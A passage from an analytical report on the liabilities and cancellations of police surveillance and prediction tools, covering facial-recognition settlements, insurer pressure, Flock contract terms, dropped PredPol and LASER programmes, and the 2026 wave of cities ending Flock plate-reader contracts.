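| New York police misconduct payouts in part of 2026, $53 million | 0.6% |

The three known settlements over false face matches add up to about $800,000, or 1.5% of that New York total. A New York official trying to reduce payouts would do better to start with other kinds of claims, though a $300,000 payout is large compared with the price of many police tools.

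Residents of a small town would notice a $300,000 settlement in their taxes. Inkster, Michigan, which has about 25,000 people, raised property taxes by an average of $178 per household to pay a $1.37 million police settlement. At that rate, a $300,000 settlement would cost each household about $39.

### What insurers require

The largest American cities usually pay claims themselves. Smaller ones buy insurance or join a risk pool, in which local governments share the cost of claims. LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* reports that about 30% of mid-sized cities buy liability insurance directly.

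An insurer that has to pay for police mistakes has a reason to prevent them. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, a 2016 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, University of Chicago law professor John Rappaport describes how insurers write model policies, pay for training and inspect departments. Some insurers also pressure departments to dismiss risky officers. Rappaport's full study appeared in the Harvard Law Review in 2017.

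Insurers can put pressure on local governments by cutting coverage or raising premiums. Schwartz describes an Idaho risk pool that gave county jails eight requirements, including a strip-search policy and at least two officers on duty at all times. The pool would cut coverage from $3 million to $1 million for counties that did not comply. Thirty-six of the 44 counties made the changes, and the other eight were mostly small and remote, with old buildings or too few staff. After a series of lawsuits in Lincoln Heights, Ohio, an insurer raised the police department's premium to more than 10% of its $800,000 budget, and the village council voted to disband the 16-member force.

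An insurer could easily write a similar condition for facial recognition, reducing coverage unless detectives found independent evidence before seeking a warrant. But the material insurers have published on police AI so far contains advice and questions rather than firm conditions like Idaho's. The MEL Safety Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Risk & Mitigation Considerations* (2024), written for towns in a New Jersey risk pool, recommends that chiefs form a working group and adopt an AI policy. In Munich Re's sponsored article *How the use of AI is evolving in US law enforcement*, one of the insurer's experts says underwriters want to see what controls police have and how they verify AI output. The expert names facial misidentification as a top concern but says the company is still working out what losses AI can cause.

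Uncertainty about losses helps explain why insurers have not done more. Rappaport argues in *An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct* (2016) that insurers may manage excessive-force claims well because they are expensive and come to light quickly. Wrongful convictions are harder for insurers to manage because claims are rare and may arrive many years later. Rappaport knew of no insurer that charged more when police failed to use double-blind line-ups, in which the officer running the line-up doesn't know who the suspect is. Wrongful arrests from face matches usually come to light sooner than wrongful convictions, but they are also rare, so insurers have few past claims to help them set a price.

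Insurers can still act without much data. Mandato (2026) reports in *Pa. Risk Pool Clarifies Coverage Hole For ICE Deals* that a Pennsylvania risk pool tightened its exclusions for claims arising from local police agreements to support federal immigration officials. A pool could do the same for claims arising from an AI tool. But insurers may also encourage departments to buy technology. Munich Re's *Staying ahead of law enforcement liability with new technology* presents plate readers, body cameras and data analytics as ways to help with problems such as the rising cost of claims.

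Scholars disagree about how much good insurers do overall. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who study insurance law, doubt that insurers' safety measures outweigh insured cities' tendency to take less care.

### What the contracts leave with the city

Bloomington's three main contracts with Flock show how a city's commitment can grow:

| Date | What the city bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Ten plate readers for two years | $66,500, including $6,500 for installation |
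| December 2024 | Two mobile camera trailers for one year | $50,000 |
| October 2025 | Four trailers for two years | $180,000 |

Yearly spending on trailers rose from $50,000 to $90,000 within a year. The city bought the first two without competitive bidding because, staff said, another vendor's trailers would not work with the Flock software police already used. Already having that software made it harder for the city to refuse the trailers.

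The contracts renew automatically unless one side gives notice at least 30 days before the term ends. The plate-reader contract renews for another two years. Flock must announce a price increase at least 60 days before the term ends, so a city that learns of the increase at that deadline has 30 days to decide whether to leave. That is little time for a council to examine the results and compare other products.

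Leaving the agreement early is harder because the city has no general right to cancel. It can end the agreement if Flock commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within 30 days, or if Flock becomes insolvent. It can also leave with 30 days' notice if it has not approved money for the contract, which gives the council some power through the budget.

Flock's contract gives the city very little protection if a plate reader makes an error. Flock excludes liability for inaccurate data and does not guarantee results. It generally limits its total liability to the previous 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Its indemnity, a promise to cover the city's losses, applies to intellectual-property claims and to injury or damage from installing the equipment, so it would not cover an innocent driver's lawsuit over an armed stop.

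Bloomington paid Flock about $134,000 in 2025. Even if the city could recover all of that, the money would cover only 7% of a settlement as large as Aurora's $1.9 million. Flock can fairly argue that it does not control how officers carry out a stop. But it can reduce misreads, and a contract that leaves nearly all of the cost with the city gives it less financial reason to do so.

Berkeley, California, received similar terms. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) estimates that the liability cap would be about $65,000 to $80,000 for each Flock programme, including plate readers, cameras and drones. Flock could end the contract if a scandal involving the city threatened Flock's reputation, but the city had no matching right. The board asked for nine changes, including a right to cancel on reasonable notice and financial penalties for unauthorised data sharing. The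 board pointed out that a city has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract.

### When a lawsuit does change practice

Detroit is the best evidence that a single case can still matter. The city's 2024 settlement with Williams limits arrest warrants and requires police to have independent evidence before they put a person found by facial recognition into a line-up, according to the ACLU, which represented him. It also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce these terms for four years.

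The settlement probably contributed to the fall in Detroit's facial recognition searches, from about 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025, but the police chief had already announced tighter rules in 2023 after Porcha Woodruff's arrest became public. The fall is not clearly a gain, because some of the searches police did not run might have helped solve violent crimes.

The new rules seem more important than the money. A city can pay $300,000 from a central fund without changing its police procedures, but it risks going back before a judge if detectives ignore a court-enforced agreement. Williams and his lawyers had to negotiate for those rules, and a person who settles only for money does not get them.

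Settlements may also change behaviour if the city pays for them directly. Vallejo, California, belonged to a risk pool that based each member's contribution largely on payroll, so police misconduct had little effect on what the city paid. By 2017, settlements involving Vallejo's police made up more than 28% of the pool's payments. The pool sharply raised the amount the city had to pay before the pool contributed, and Vallejo left in 2018 for coverage with a much larger deductible and rising premiums.

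*Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark, 2026) compares Vallejo with a weighted combination of other Californian jurisdictions that had followed a similar path before the change. After several months, Vallejo's police were clearing about 30 more violent crimes a month than expected, close to double the earlier rate. Outside complaints against officers fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations the department started itself rose from 6 to 12.

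Insurance alone probably doesn't explain an effect that large. The study covers only one city, which appointed a dedicated risk manager at the same time, and an increase in solved crimes doesn't show that police violated fewer people's rights. Still, the result is evidence that liability can affect police work. It also suggests that a city could make police more careful by charging the department part of each settlement and letting it keep part of any savings.

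### Making the council vote first

Some cities require police to explain a surveillance tool in public before they buy it. Berkeley's ordinance requires a report and a council vote on each proposed technology, and the Police Accountability Board reviews the proposal. New York City's weaker POST Act requires police to publish rules for using their surveillance tools and the tools' likely impact, but it does not require the council to approve purchases.

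Bloomington had no such law in November 2024, when the city's controller approved the no-bid purchase of the first two trailers one working day after staff requested it. In March 2026, more than two years after the first Flock contract, the council called for a pause on expanding the plate-reader programme and a briefing on its total cost, error rates and rules. It also said it intended to write an ordinance.

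The evidence that these laws change decisions comes from individual cases, which suggest that the laws affect the terms of a purchase more than whether it goes ahead. Oakland approved its Flock contract seven to one, but only after significant changes to it. In Berkeley, the board found that the police department's reports had left out several important contract terms. It had received the full agreement less than 27 hours before its meeting, and it asked the council to delay the vote.

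A guide from the vendor Flock Safety praises police agencies that brief city managers early and meet council members before they vote. This is ordinary lobbying and can give officials useful information, but a council also needs someone with no stake in the purchase to check the figures.

A council's refusal to pay may not be final either. In Troy, New York, the council voted not to fund the city's Flock contract, but the mayor kept the cameras running through an emergency order, according to Police1's *N.Y. mayor's emergency order to keep ALPR program active*. The council and the mayor later agreed on new rules for the cameras and a further 60-day review.

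Another weakness of Berkeley's process is that it assessed plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones separately. The board wanted one assessment of the whole system, including whether police needed dedicated technology staff to run it. When each tool is assessed separately, the extra work could seem small enough for existing staff to absorb, even if all four together would require the city to hire someone.

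## Predictive policing programmes that departments dropped

Most departments that gave up crime prediction did so quietly. Palo Alto's city council approved $20,000 for PredPol in January 2013 as part of a $105,397 bundle of police equipment. It passed the bundle without discussion, and the staff report did not name the product. Levitsky's *Mountain View, Palo Alto police dabbled with crime prediction software* later reported that a Palo Alto councilwoman and two mayors of neighbouring Mountain View, one current and one former, had never heard of the software. By then both police departments had stopped using it.

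Departments' decisions to drop predictive policing programmes are useful evidence because the officials who made them had seen the software in use. But a department may give the reason that is easiest to defend, so it helps to compare each explanation with audits and the order of events.

### Who stopped and what they said

*Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the US association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), lists nine American cities that ended or banned predictive policing. The table includes all of them except New Orleans and adds other cases. Dashes mark missing details.

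| Place | Product | Years | Price | Stated reason | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, California | PredPol | 2011 to 2017, banned in 2020 | – | Conflict with residents | Community-focused policing |
| Los Angeles | LASER | 2011 to 2019 | $900,000, federal grants | Inconsistent data | A new data-driven programme |
| Los Angeles | PredPol | 2011 to 2020 | Free in 2019 | Pandemic budget cuts | A new data-driven programme |
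| Chicago | Risk scores for individuals | 2012 to 2019 | $3.8 million, federal grants | – | Referrals by other means |
| Palo Alto, California | PredPol | 2013 to 2015 | $20,000, state grant | No value | No prediction software |
| Mountain View, California | PredPol | 2013 to 2018 | $12,500, then $14,000 a year | Mixed results | An in-house analyst |
| Milpitas, California | PredPol | 2013 to 2014 | $12,500 a year, state grant | Minimal benefit | Existing crime tracking |
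| Rio Rancho, New Mexico | PredPol | Ended by 2019 | – | Nothing new | – |
| Hagerstown, Maryland | PredPol | Ended 2018 | $15,000 a year | Skewed data, little effect | – |
| Elgin, Illinois | PredPol | 2018 to 2020 | – | Officers doubted it | – |
| Pittsburgh | City hot-spot programme | Suspended 2020 | – | Racial bias | – |
| Kent, England | PredPol | 2013 to 2018 | About £100,000 a year | Hard to show less crime | – |
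| Baden-Württemberg, Germany | Precobs | 2015 to 2019 | – | Too few burglaries | – |
| Oakland, California | PredPol, never bought | Declined in 2015 | $150,000 for two years | Public trust | Community policing |

Kent Police said that PredPol had been good at predicting where crime would happen, but that it was hard to show it had reduced crime. In the earlier trial, the algorithm predicted crime more accurately than Kent's analyst, but officers did not patrol the areas it flagged, so the trial could not show whether acting on its predictions reduced crime.

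The Precobs software identifies burglaries that a professional is likely to repeat nearby within days. Baden-Württemberg tested it around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, where researchers found at most a moderate effect. The state dropped it after burglary fell so far that the software had few cases to work from. Bavaria, another early user, later dropped it too.

### Little benefit and too few officers

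The most common explanation for dropping these programmes is that the software did not help. Milpitas, a Californian city, signed a three-year, $37,000 contract for PredPol in 2013 and stopped using it after roughly a year. Police chief Steve Pangelinan said "the minimal benefit did not justify continuing costs", according to Government Technology's *Milpitas, Calif., Police Department Nixes Predictive Policing Contract*. The department often did not have enough officers to cover the predicted places and respond to urgent calls. Pangelinan also said that the department's own crime tracking was often more accurate than PredPol.

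He gave no figures for that comparison, but the timing is consistent with his account. Serious crime in Milpitas rose by 2% in 2013 and 4% in 2014, then fell by more than 8% in 2015, after the department stopped using the software. Dropping PredPol did no obvious harm, but crime rises and falls for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the software was useless. Pangelinan dropped it even though the city had paid almost nothing in fees. A state grant had covered the $12,500 for the first year, and he said there had been no real cost to the city.

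Several other departments said they learned nothing new from the predictions. In Rio Rancho, PredPol marked a remote patch of desert as a hot zone for car theft after thieves dumped one vehicle there. "It never panned out", police captain Andrew Rodriguez told the Los Angeles Times in an interview excerpted in *Police Departments Begin Dumping Faulty Pre-Crime A.I. Programs* (2019). Police in Campbell, California, tried the software for about a year and found that it gave them information they already had, according to Techwire's *Firm's Predictive Policing Software Uses AI, Gets Mixed Results*.

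Hagerstown's police commissioned a study before cancelling their predictive policing programme. It found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions, probably because the records gave the station's address as the scene of the crime. This fault was correctable and lay more in the department's data than in the algorithm. The study also found that the software was ineffective.

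Departments judged the software partly by poor tests. A Palo Alto spokeswoman complained that police "weren't solving a higher rate of crime" with PredPol, although it was meant to prevent crimes rather than solve them. Police in Richmond, California, cancelled a three-year contract halfway through because they found no measurable effect. Their spokesman told Motherboard's *Minority Retort* that he could call the software a success, because usually nothing happened while officers were in the boxes it marked for patrol, or a failure, because sometimes a crime happened anyway. Only a comparison with similar unpatrolled places could have shown whether the patrols prevented crime.

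Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, disputed the idea that experienced officers don't need the software, arguing that most officers know their top one or two hot spots but not their fourth. He also told Motherboard that he didn't understand why departments had backed out, since PredPol supplied the predictions and police decided what to do with them. That description of the product is fair, but police chiefs also have to pay for patrols of the predicted areas.

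PredPol's chief executive recommended that officers spend six minutes per hour in each box the software flagged. Plainfield, New Jersey, where officers hardly used the software, received about 80 predictions a day, each covering a shift of 11 and a quarter hours. Following the recommendation would have taken up to 90 officer hours a day, or less if predictions for different crimes covered the same place. At $32 an hour, the rate Shreveport paid its officers, 90 hours a day comes to about $1 million a year, roughly 50 times the licence fee. Salinas, California, paid $25,000 for a two-year test and did not renew. Its police chief said that officers had 20 minutes a day for each hot spot, when the recommendation was 171 minutes.

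The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) reports that police made 24,247 visits in January 2019 to PredPol boxes, the small areas where the software predicted crime. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so in most cases officers were probably driving past. The two most heavily patrolled boxes contained police buildings.

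Elgin's police department started using the software in February 2018 and stopped in July 2020, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Elgin Police Department*. The Markup reports that when the department passed on officers' doubts, the company warned that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime. The warning came after the city had signed, too late to inform that decision.

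Price alone rarely explains a cancellation. Police in Los Gatos, California, found PredPol useful for briefing patrol officers but decided that $5,000 to $7,000 a year was too much. PredPol's own researchers put the cost of a burglary at $6,676, so the software had to prevent only about one extra burglary a year to cover that fee. Either the department doubted that it did even that, or it noticed that most of the benefit of preventing a burglary goes to the victim, not the police budget.

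### How Los Angeles lost confidence in LASER

LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, was meant to reduce gun violence. Under the programme, the police department sent patrols to zones where gun crime clustered and asked each police area to keep a list of at least 12 "chronic offenders".

Analysts originally gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. They added one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, which in practice meant an officer's note of a stop linked to a gun incident. The people with the most points went on the list. Officers could then seek them out, and further stops could add to their points.

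The inspector general's staff visited eight areas that had used LASER for more than two years. Five areas took informal suggestions from officers about whom to list, and two ignored the points. Three had listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Two did nothing about the people on their lists. Across the city, most people listed had few or no contacts with police, often because officers could not find them.

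The data on LASER's zones were no better. Records showed police cars spending 138,498 hours in the zones in 2018, but about half of that time came from parked, empty cars, and three areas had drawn a zone around a police building. Violent crime fell 5% inside the zones that year and 4% outside. The best evidence in LASER's favour was a 56% fall in homicides in its first area, Newton, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The consultancy that reported this fall had helped to design LASER and received $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 spent on the programme.

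The department suspended the lists in August 2018, weeks after a special public meeting on its data-driven programmes, but the public did not learn of this until March 2019, the month the inspector general published the audit. On 9 April, members of the civilian commission that oversees the police questioned whether the programmes worked. Chief Michel Moore defended the programmes, crediting them with the lowest crime rates in years. The next day he and other leaders ended what remained of LASER.

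When the Los Angeles Police Department ended a data-driven programme touted as a way to target violent offenders, its spokesman said of the data, "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back." Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith called the decision a "recognition that the programs have eroded public trust" (Los Angeles Times, *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders*, 2019).

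The audit fully supports the spokesman's complaint about the data. But the inspector general had recommended written rules, an appeal process and independent evaluation rather than closure, and the department was already drafting a revised version. Bad records could have justified repairing the programme, but public opposition, which had grown since the 2018 meeting, better explains why the department ended it entirely the day after the commission met.

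### Budget as the stated reason in Los Angeles

The LAPD used PredPol for another year. In a memo of 15 April 2020, Moore ended its use immediately, citing the pandemic, a freeze on new contracts and the mayor's orders to cut spending. He said elsewhere that he would rather not spend a projected "hundreds of thousands of dollars" on it, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias*. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software for years, told BuzzFeed News the decision was "clearly the community rising up". The coalition had organised a letter against PredPol from 450 academics the previous October.

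The city did face a budget crisis. Eight days after the memo, the Los Angeles Police Department (2020) wrote to a council committee about the pandemic's damage to the city's revenue. Moore's explanation is more plausible because, according to the audit, the department was getting PredPol free in March 2019, so in 2020 he may well have been deciding whether to start paying.

But the same audit gave him little reason to pay for PredPol. The inspector general could not tell whether it had reduced crime, because the department's two systems for recording patrol time in the boxes disagreed badly. For the Devonshire area, one showed 3,877 hours and the other 901 for the same year. In KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing*, law professor Andrew Ferguson said that after ten years and enough public pressure "it was an easy decision to just pull the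 plug".

A rough calculation supports Ferguson. If PredPol cost $300,000 a year, it would have needed to prevent about 79 thefts from vehicles annually to cover that, at the value per theft its researchers used. That is fewer than four a year in each of the city's 21 police areas, not counting patrol time. A chief with good evidence of even a small effect would have had a strong case for keeping the software. Moore acted in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and PredPol was easy to cut because of the lack of evidence and the protests.

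### Chicago's grant runs out

Chicago's list of 426 people in 2013 grew into a system that scored everybody the police had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the system's faults. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect arrests or shootings in that time. A shooting victim with no arrest record got no score, although the system was supposed to identify likely victims. One district commander thought about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed this for 16%.

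RAND evaluated the first version of the model and found that it made no difference to people's risk of being shot. By the time the results came out, the department had revised the model repeatedly and was using the fifth version, so the finding applied to one the police no longer used. Nobody evaluated versions two to five.

Thomas (2024), in *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*, attributes the closure to the inspector general's concerns. The dates suggest that money mattered at least as much. Police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they intended to end the scores, the federal grant expired on 30 September, and the scores ended on 1 November. The inspector general's advisory appeared the following January. The department had no plan for running the system without the grant, and the university that built it had not handed over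 the algorithm. However, the inspector general's staff were already reviewing the system, and their questions may have made new funding less attractive.

Chicago had used the scores to find people to warn and offer help. It kept that programme but found people for it in other ways, so the police could go on using very little of what the $3.8 million had paid for.

### Trust, bias and bans

Oakland dropped its plan to use PredPol before spending anything on it. In January 2015, Tim Birch, the police department's head of research and planning, persuaded the mayor to earmark $150,000 for the software. Assistant chief Paul Figueroa objected that it could direct extra scrutiny at some neighbourhoods and damage trust in a city with a history of police scandals. After more research, Birch agreed and withdrew the request in April. He accepted that the software might reduce crime but thought the unintended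 consequences would be "even more damaging".

Birch feared a loss of trust, which an account limited to public money would leave out. No trial had measured that loss, so his decision was a judgement about Oakland and is not evidence of PredPol's effects.

Santa Cruz was an early adopter of predictive policing. Its police department began experimenting with it in 2011, after losing 10 of its 104 officers over a decade in which the city's population grew, according to Popular Science's *The Santa Cruz Experiment* (2011). KQED reports that the programme ended in 2017, when Andy Mills became police chief. Yet Techwire reported in 2019 that Santa Cruz police were still trying out PredPol and that Mills found its advice on when to patrol helpful. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless some use continued after the official end.

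By June 2020, Mills supported a ban. He told the council that predictive policing had "put officers in conflict with communities", and said the ban should last until peer-reviewed science had proved the technology. The council voted for it unanimously. Results from PredPol's Los Angeles trial had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal five years earlier, though the company's founders were among the paper's authors.

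Pittsburgh suspended its programme the same month over concerns about racial bias and later restricted the technology by ordinance. New Orleans banned predictive policing in December 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021. All four decisions came within eight months of the start of the summer 2020 protests over police violence. No major new trial appeared in that period, so the change in public opinion is the more likely cause.

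The bans in Oakland and Santa Cruz probably ended little active predictive policing, because Oakland had never bought PredPol and Santa Cruz had at least officially stopped using it. But they make it harder for a later chief to start or resume it, which matters because a department can acquire a product through a free trial or a grant without a council debate.

Lawsuits played a smaller part. Pasco County, Florida, paid a settlement and admitted violating residents' rights under its person-based programme. The Los Angeles campaigners also sued, but to obtain records about LASER rather than to close it.

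### What became of PredPol

PredPol was moving away from prediction well before it closed. Its chief executive told KQED in 2020 that prediction was "only a small part of what we do", and the company renamed itself Geolitica the next year. In 2022 it offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic daily patrol guidance. San Ramon bought the cheapest, which, like the middle level, let commanders choose their own patrol areas and see where officers had spent their time.

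Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers but not its senior managers, and moved its customers to Resource Router, a patrol-management product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had bought some of Geolitica's algorithms but none of its crime-prediction code.

SoundThinking remained involved in prediction after that. In 2018 it had bought HunchLab, the forecasting software used in the Philadelphia experiment, which became the basis for Resource Router. A former PredPol customer may therefore have moved from one forecasting system to another without choosing to. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), one speaker, Bueermann, suggested that AI forecasts of this kind could become a standard part of police software. If that happens, departments will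 find it harder to judge whether the forecasts are worth having, because the forecasts won't have their own price or renewal date.

### Legal limits and new programmes

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The ban doesn't cover software that predicts where crime will happen, so it wouldn't prevent a German state from buying Precobs again.

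The word "solely" is open to interpretation. A score like Chicago's would probably be illegal in the EU if officers acted on it alone. The legality of a list like LASER's would be harder to judge, because analysts drew it up from arrest reports and commanders approved it.

In the United States, most limits on predictive policing are local. In January 2024, seven members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding prediction projects until it could ensure they would not discriminate. A funding halt would have reached further than a city ban, because federal grants paid for both the LASER programme in Los Angeles and Chicago's risk scores.

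Britain is expanding its use of predictive policing. At least 14 forces had used or considered it by 2021, according to Thomas, and in 2024 a coalition of 17 campaign groups called for a ban. In August 2025 the government instead announced an AI crime map for England and Wales, with £4 million for prototypes and the aim of having a working system by 2030. The map is meant to show where crime is likely to occur, so forces that use it will face the same problem Kent did in turning a good forecast into less crime.

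404 Media revealed in September 2026 that the US Border Patrol runs units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The teams examine Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police, who stop the drivers for some other reason. In Montana, police stopped Kyle Olson over an obstructed licence plate and charged him with drink-driving, according to Techdirt's *Predictive policing*. An agent had written that law enforcement databases suggested financial patterns associated with drug dealing.

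Tim Cushing of Techdirt believes software flags these drivers from bank records collected in bulk. The agent's document, as quoted, describes a person reviewing databases and does not show how much of the selection is automatic. Either way, a federal agency makes the prediction, while the local police department supplies the officers and may face any claim over the stop. The department has no contract it could decline to renew.

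### Departments that carry on unnoticed

The known cases are a skewed sample. Nine of the departments discussed here are in or near the San Francisco Bay Area, where reporters requested records and phoned police about PredPol. Departments elsewhere may have dropped or kept the software without anyone asking them about it.

Some customers were satisfied with the software. A sergeant at the University of California, Berkeley, told Techwire in 2019 that it seemed effective, though he called this anecdotal. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) identified dozens of other customers only because an unprotected server held their predictions.

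Surveys don't show clearly how common predictive policing is. In a 2014 poll by the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders, 38% of departments said they already used it and 70% expected to within five years. Two years later, PredPol, one of the best-known vendors, had only about 60 customers. Many of the departments polled must therefore have meant something broader, such as hot-spot maps.

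PredPol's customer numbers give a rough idea of how many departments left. Motherboard counted more than 60 customers in 2016. In 2019 PredPol's chief executive still claimed 60, although Techwire put the number at about 50. Several departments had cancelled in between, so new customers must have replaced at least some of them. In 2021 EFF put the number at around 38 cities but warned that it might since have become much higher.

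## Cancelled contracts for cameras, gunshot sensors and data platforms

Departments dropped crime-forecasting software a few at a time, often without anyone outside the police noticing. By contrast, about 200 American cities, towns and counties decided to get rid of their license plate readers between August and late October 2026, many after long public arguments. Almost all were Flock Safety customers.

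### How many governments have left Flock

TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 214 cities and counties dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026, 90 of them in August. The count comes from Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance. California deputies held its director, Brian Hofer, at gunpoint in 2018 because a stolen-car list was out of date.

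Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* groups together contracts that governments terminated, suspended or declined to renew, though these decisions have different effects. A city that suspends its cameras may switch them back on a month later, and one that declines to renew may keep using them until the contract ends. The dates are approximate because they reflect a vote, an announcement or a news report rather than the day the cameras were switched off.

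The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over plate readers in two cities, keeps a stricter list. It starts in January 2025 and excludes pauses and changes of vendor. By 22 October 2026 it had 284 entries covering 282 governments, because Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, each appear twice.

The number of entries jumped from 22 in July to 86 in August and 89 in September. The first 22 days of October had 30, about half of September's daily pace, although the institute may still add October cases.

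More places have since dropped Flock's license plate cameras. The police chief of Alexandria, Virginia, cancelled the city's contract on 27 October (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*). San Diego followed in November. In December, the council president of Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract expire on Christmas Day because of lost trust and allegations of misuse (Focal News, 2026, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*).

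The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) counted about 23 city councils that had voted against the cameras in 2026 by early August, while the Institute for Justice has 58 entries for January to July. The Examiner's count is lower partly because sheriffs, police chiefs and mayors often end these contracts without a council vote.

### Whether Flock is still growing

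Flock said in August that its new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one, and that more than 5,000 communities used its products. It did not say how many new customers it had.

The ratio means little without knowing what Flock counts as a non-renewal. When Flock made the claim, Secure Justice had recorded 165 contract endings of all kinds in 2026. Ten new cities for each would be 1,650 in eight months. But on the Institute for Justice's list, about 34 governments let a contract lapse or withdrew its funding from January to August, and most of the others cancelled early. If Flock counted only those 34, it would need about 340 new cities for the same ratio. The claim also came before September, the month with the most endings on the institute's list.

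Going by the figure of 5,000 communities, most of Flock's customers have stayed. The 282 governments on the institute's list equal less than 6% of that total, and they left over almost two years. But the 175 entries for August and September equal 3.5% in two months, and at that pace Flock would lose about a fifth of its customers in a year.

Neither side's count of cancellations measures the size of the network, because El Paso, Texas, with 150 cameras, counts the same as Santa Cruz, California, with eight. Even El Paso's cameras were about 0.2% of the 80,000 to 100,000 devices that the ACLU attributes to Flock.

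Flock's finances provide some independent evidence. *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs on 2 December after growing more slowly than it had expected. Flock had employed about 1,600 people before a round of voluntary departures in October (Primack, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, 2026), so it lost more than a third of its staff in about two months. Investors had valued it at $8.4 billion in April.

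The layoffs suggest that gains in new cities were worth less to Flock than the ten-to-one ratio implies. They don't disprove the claim, because a company that hired for rapid growth can cut jobs while still gaining customers. Drones are now Flock's fastest-growing product line, so the company as a whole could also be growing while its plate-reader business shrinks.

### The reasons governments gave

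The Institute for Justice describes each case in a sentence or so, which is enough to sort the stated reasons roughly. Some descriptions are ambiguous, and a few fit two rows.

| Stated reason | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data, or how safe it is | 28 | Saint Paul, Minnesota; Methuen, Massachusetts; Hutto, Texas |
| Price, lost funding or better uses for the money | 24 | Rowan County, North Carolina; Itasca County, Minnesota; Killingworth, Connecticut |
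| Misuse by police | 10 | Chandler, Arizona; Stow, Massachusetts; Chesterton, Indiana |
| Florida's ban on cameras along state roads | 8 | Panama City; Live Oak |
| Access by immigration or other federal agents | 6 | Woodburn, Oregon; Dutchtown, Missouri |
| Too little use or too few results | 5 | Salida, Colorado; Clearwater County, Idaho |
| Theft or vandalism of cameras | 3 | St. Louis County, Minnesota; King William County, Virginia |
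| A false match or false arrest | 2 | Cumberland, Rhode Island; Farmington, Arkansas |
| Staff time spent checking alerts | 0 | – |

For the other 200 or so entries, the institute gives either a general reason, such as residents' opposition, privacy or lost trust, or no reason.

Errors rarely appear in this list, although the institute has separately collected dozens of cases in which police stopped, held at gunpoint or jailed innocent drivers after plate-reader mistakes. Cumberland's council voted six to one to end its camera contract in response to a false-arrest lawsuit related to the cameras, without waiting to learn what the suit would cost. In Farmington, police recommended ending the contract after a false hit and because cameras pointed at private property.

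No government on the list gave staff time as its reason. That is not surprising, since departments rarely record the hours.

Price mattered more than the public argument about surveillance might suggest, and the timing of the decisions supports this. A government that mainly wants to save money can usually wait until its paid term ends, while one that objects to the cameras will want them turned off immediately. Nine of the 24 governments that cited money ended their contracts early, compared with nearly three-quarters of the rest.

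The table probably undercounts immigration as a reason for cancellation. The institute gives no reason for the decision in Albany, California, but *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that concerns about privacy and surveillance there centred on immigration. The institute attributes Austin's non-renewal to a "backlash", which *Procurement Power* (Hamid, 2025) describes as a rejection of a national network used for immigration enforcement. Two Illinois suburbs, Oak Park and Evanston, ended their contracts after a state investigation into data sharing. The police oversight board in Berkeley, California (Berkeley PAB, 2026) notes that Illinois auditors found Flock broke state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to the state's licence plate data.

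It probably also undercounts cancellations over lack of results. The institute attributes the decisions of Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, to community pushback. Hamid says officials there asked for evidence that the cameras worked and received none. Both accounts could be true, since residents often raise several objections at the same meeting. Hamid writes for EFF, which campaigns against the cameras, and the institute also takes a side in the debate.

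Useful results may not be enough to save a contract. Police in Woodburn credited Flock with helping to clear 26 cases in eight months, but the city ended its contract for good in June 2026 after an audit found that US immigration authorities had gained access to the data.

Becky Daggett, the mayor of Flagstaff, Arizona, told NPR (2026) that she first hoped to keep the city's Flock cameras with stronger safeguards, but came to see that residents had lost trust in the company. The council then voted to leave Flock. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, which had earlier replaced PredPol with an analyst, left Flock in February 2026 after unauthorised access to its data. Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras.

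### Los Angeles: a dispute about data

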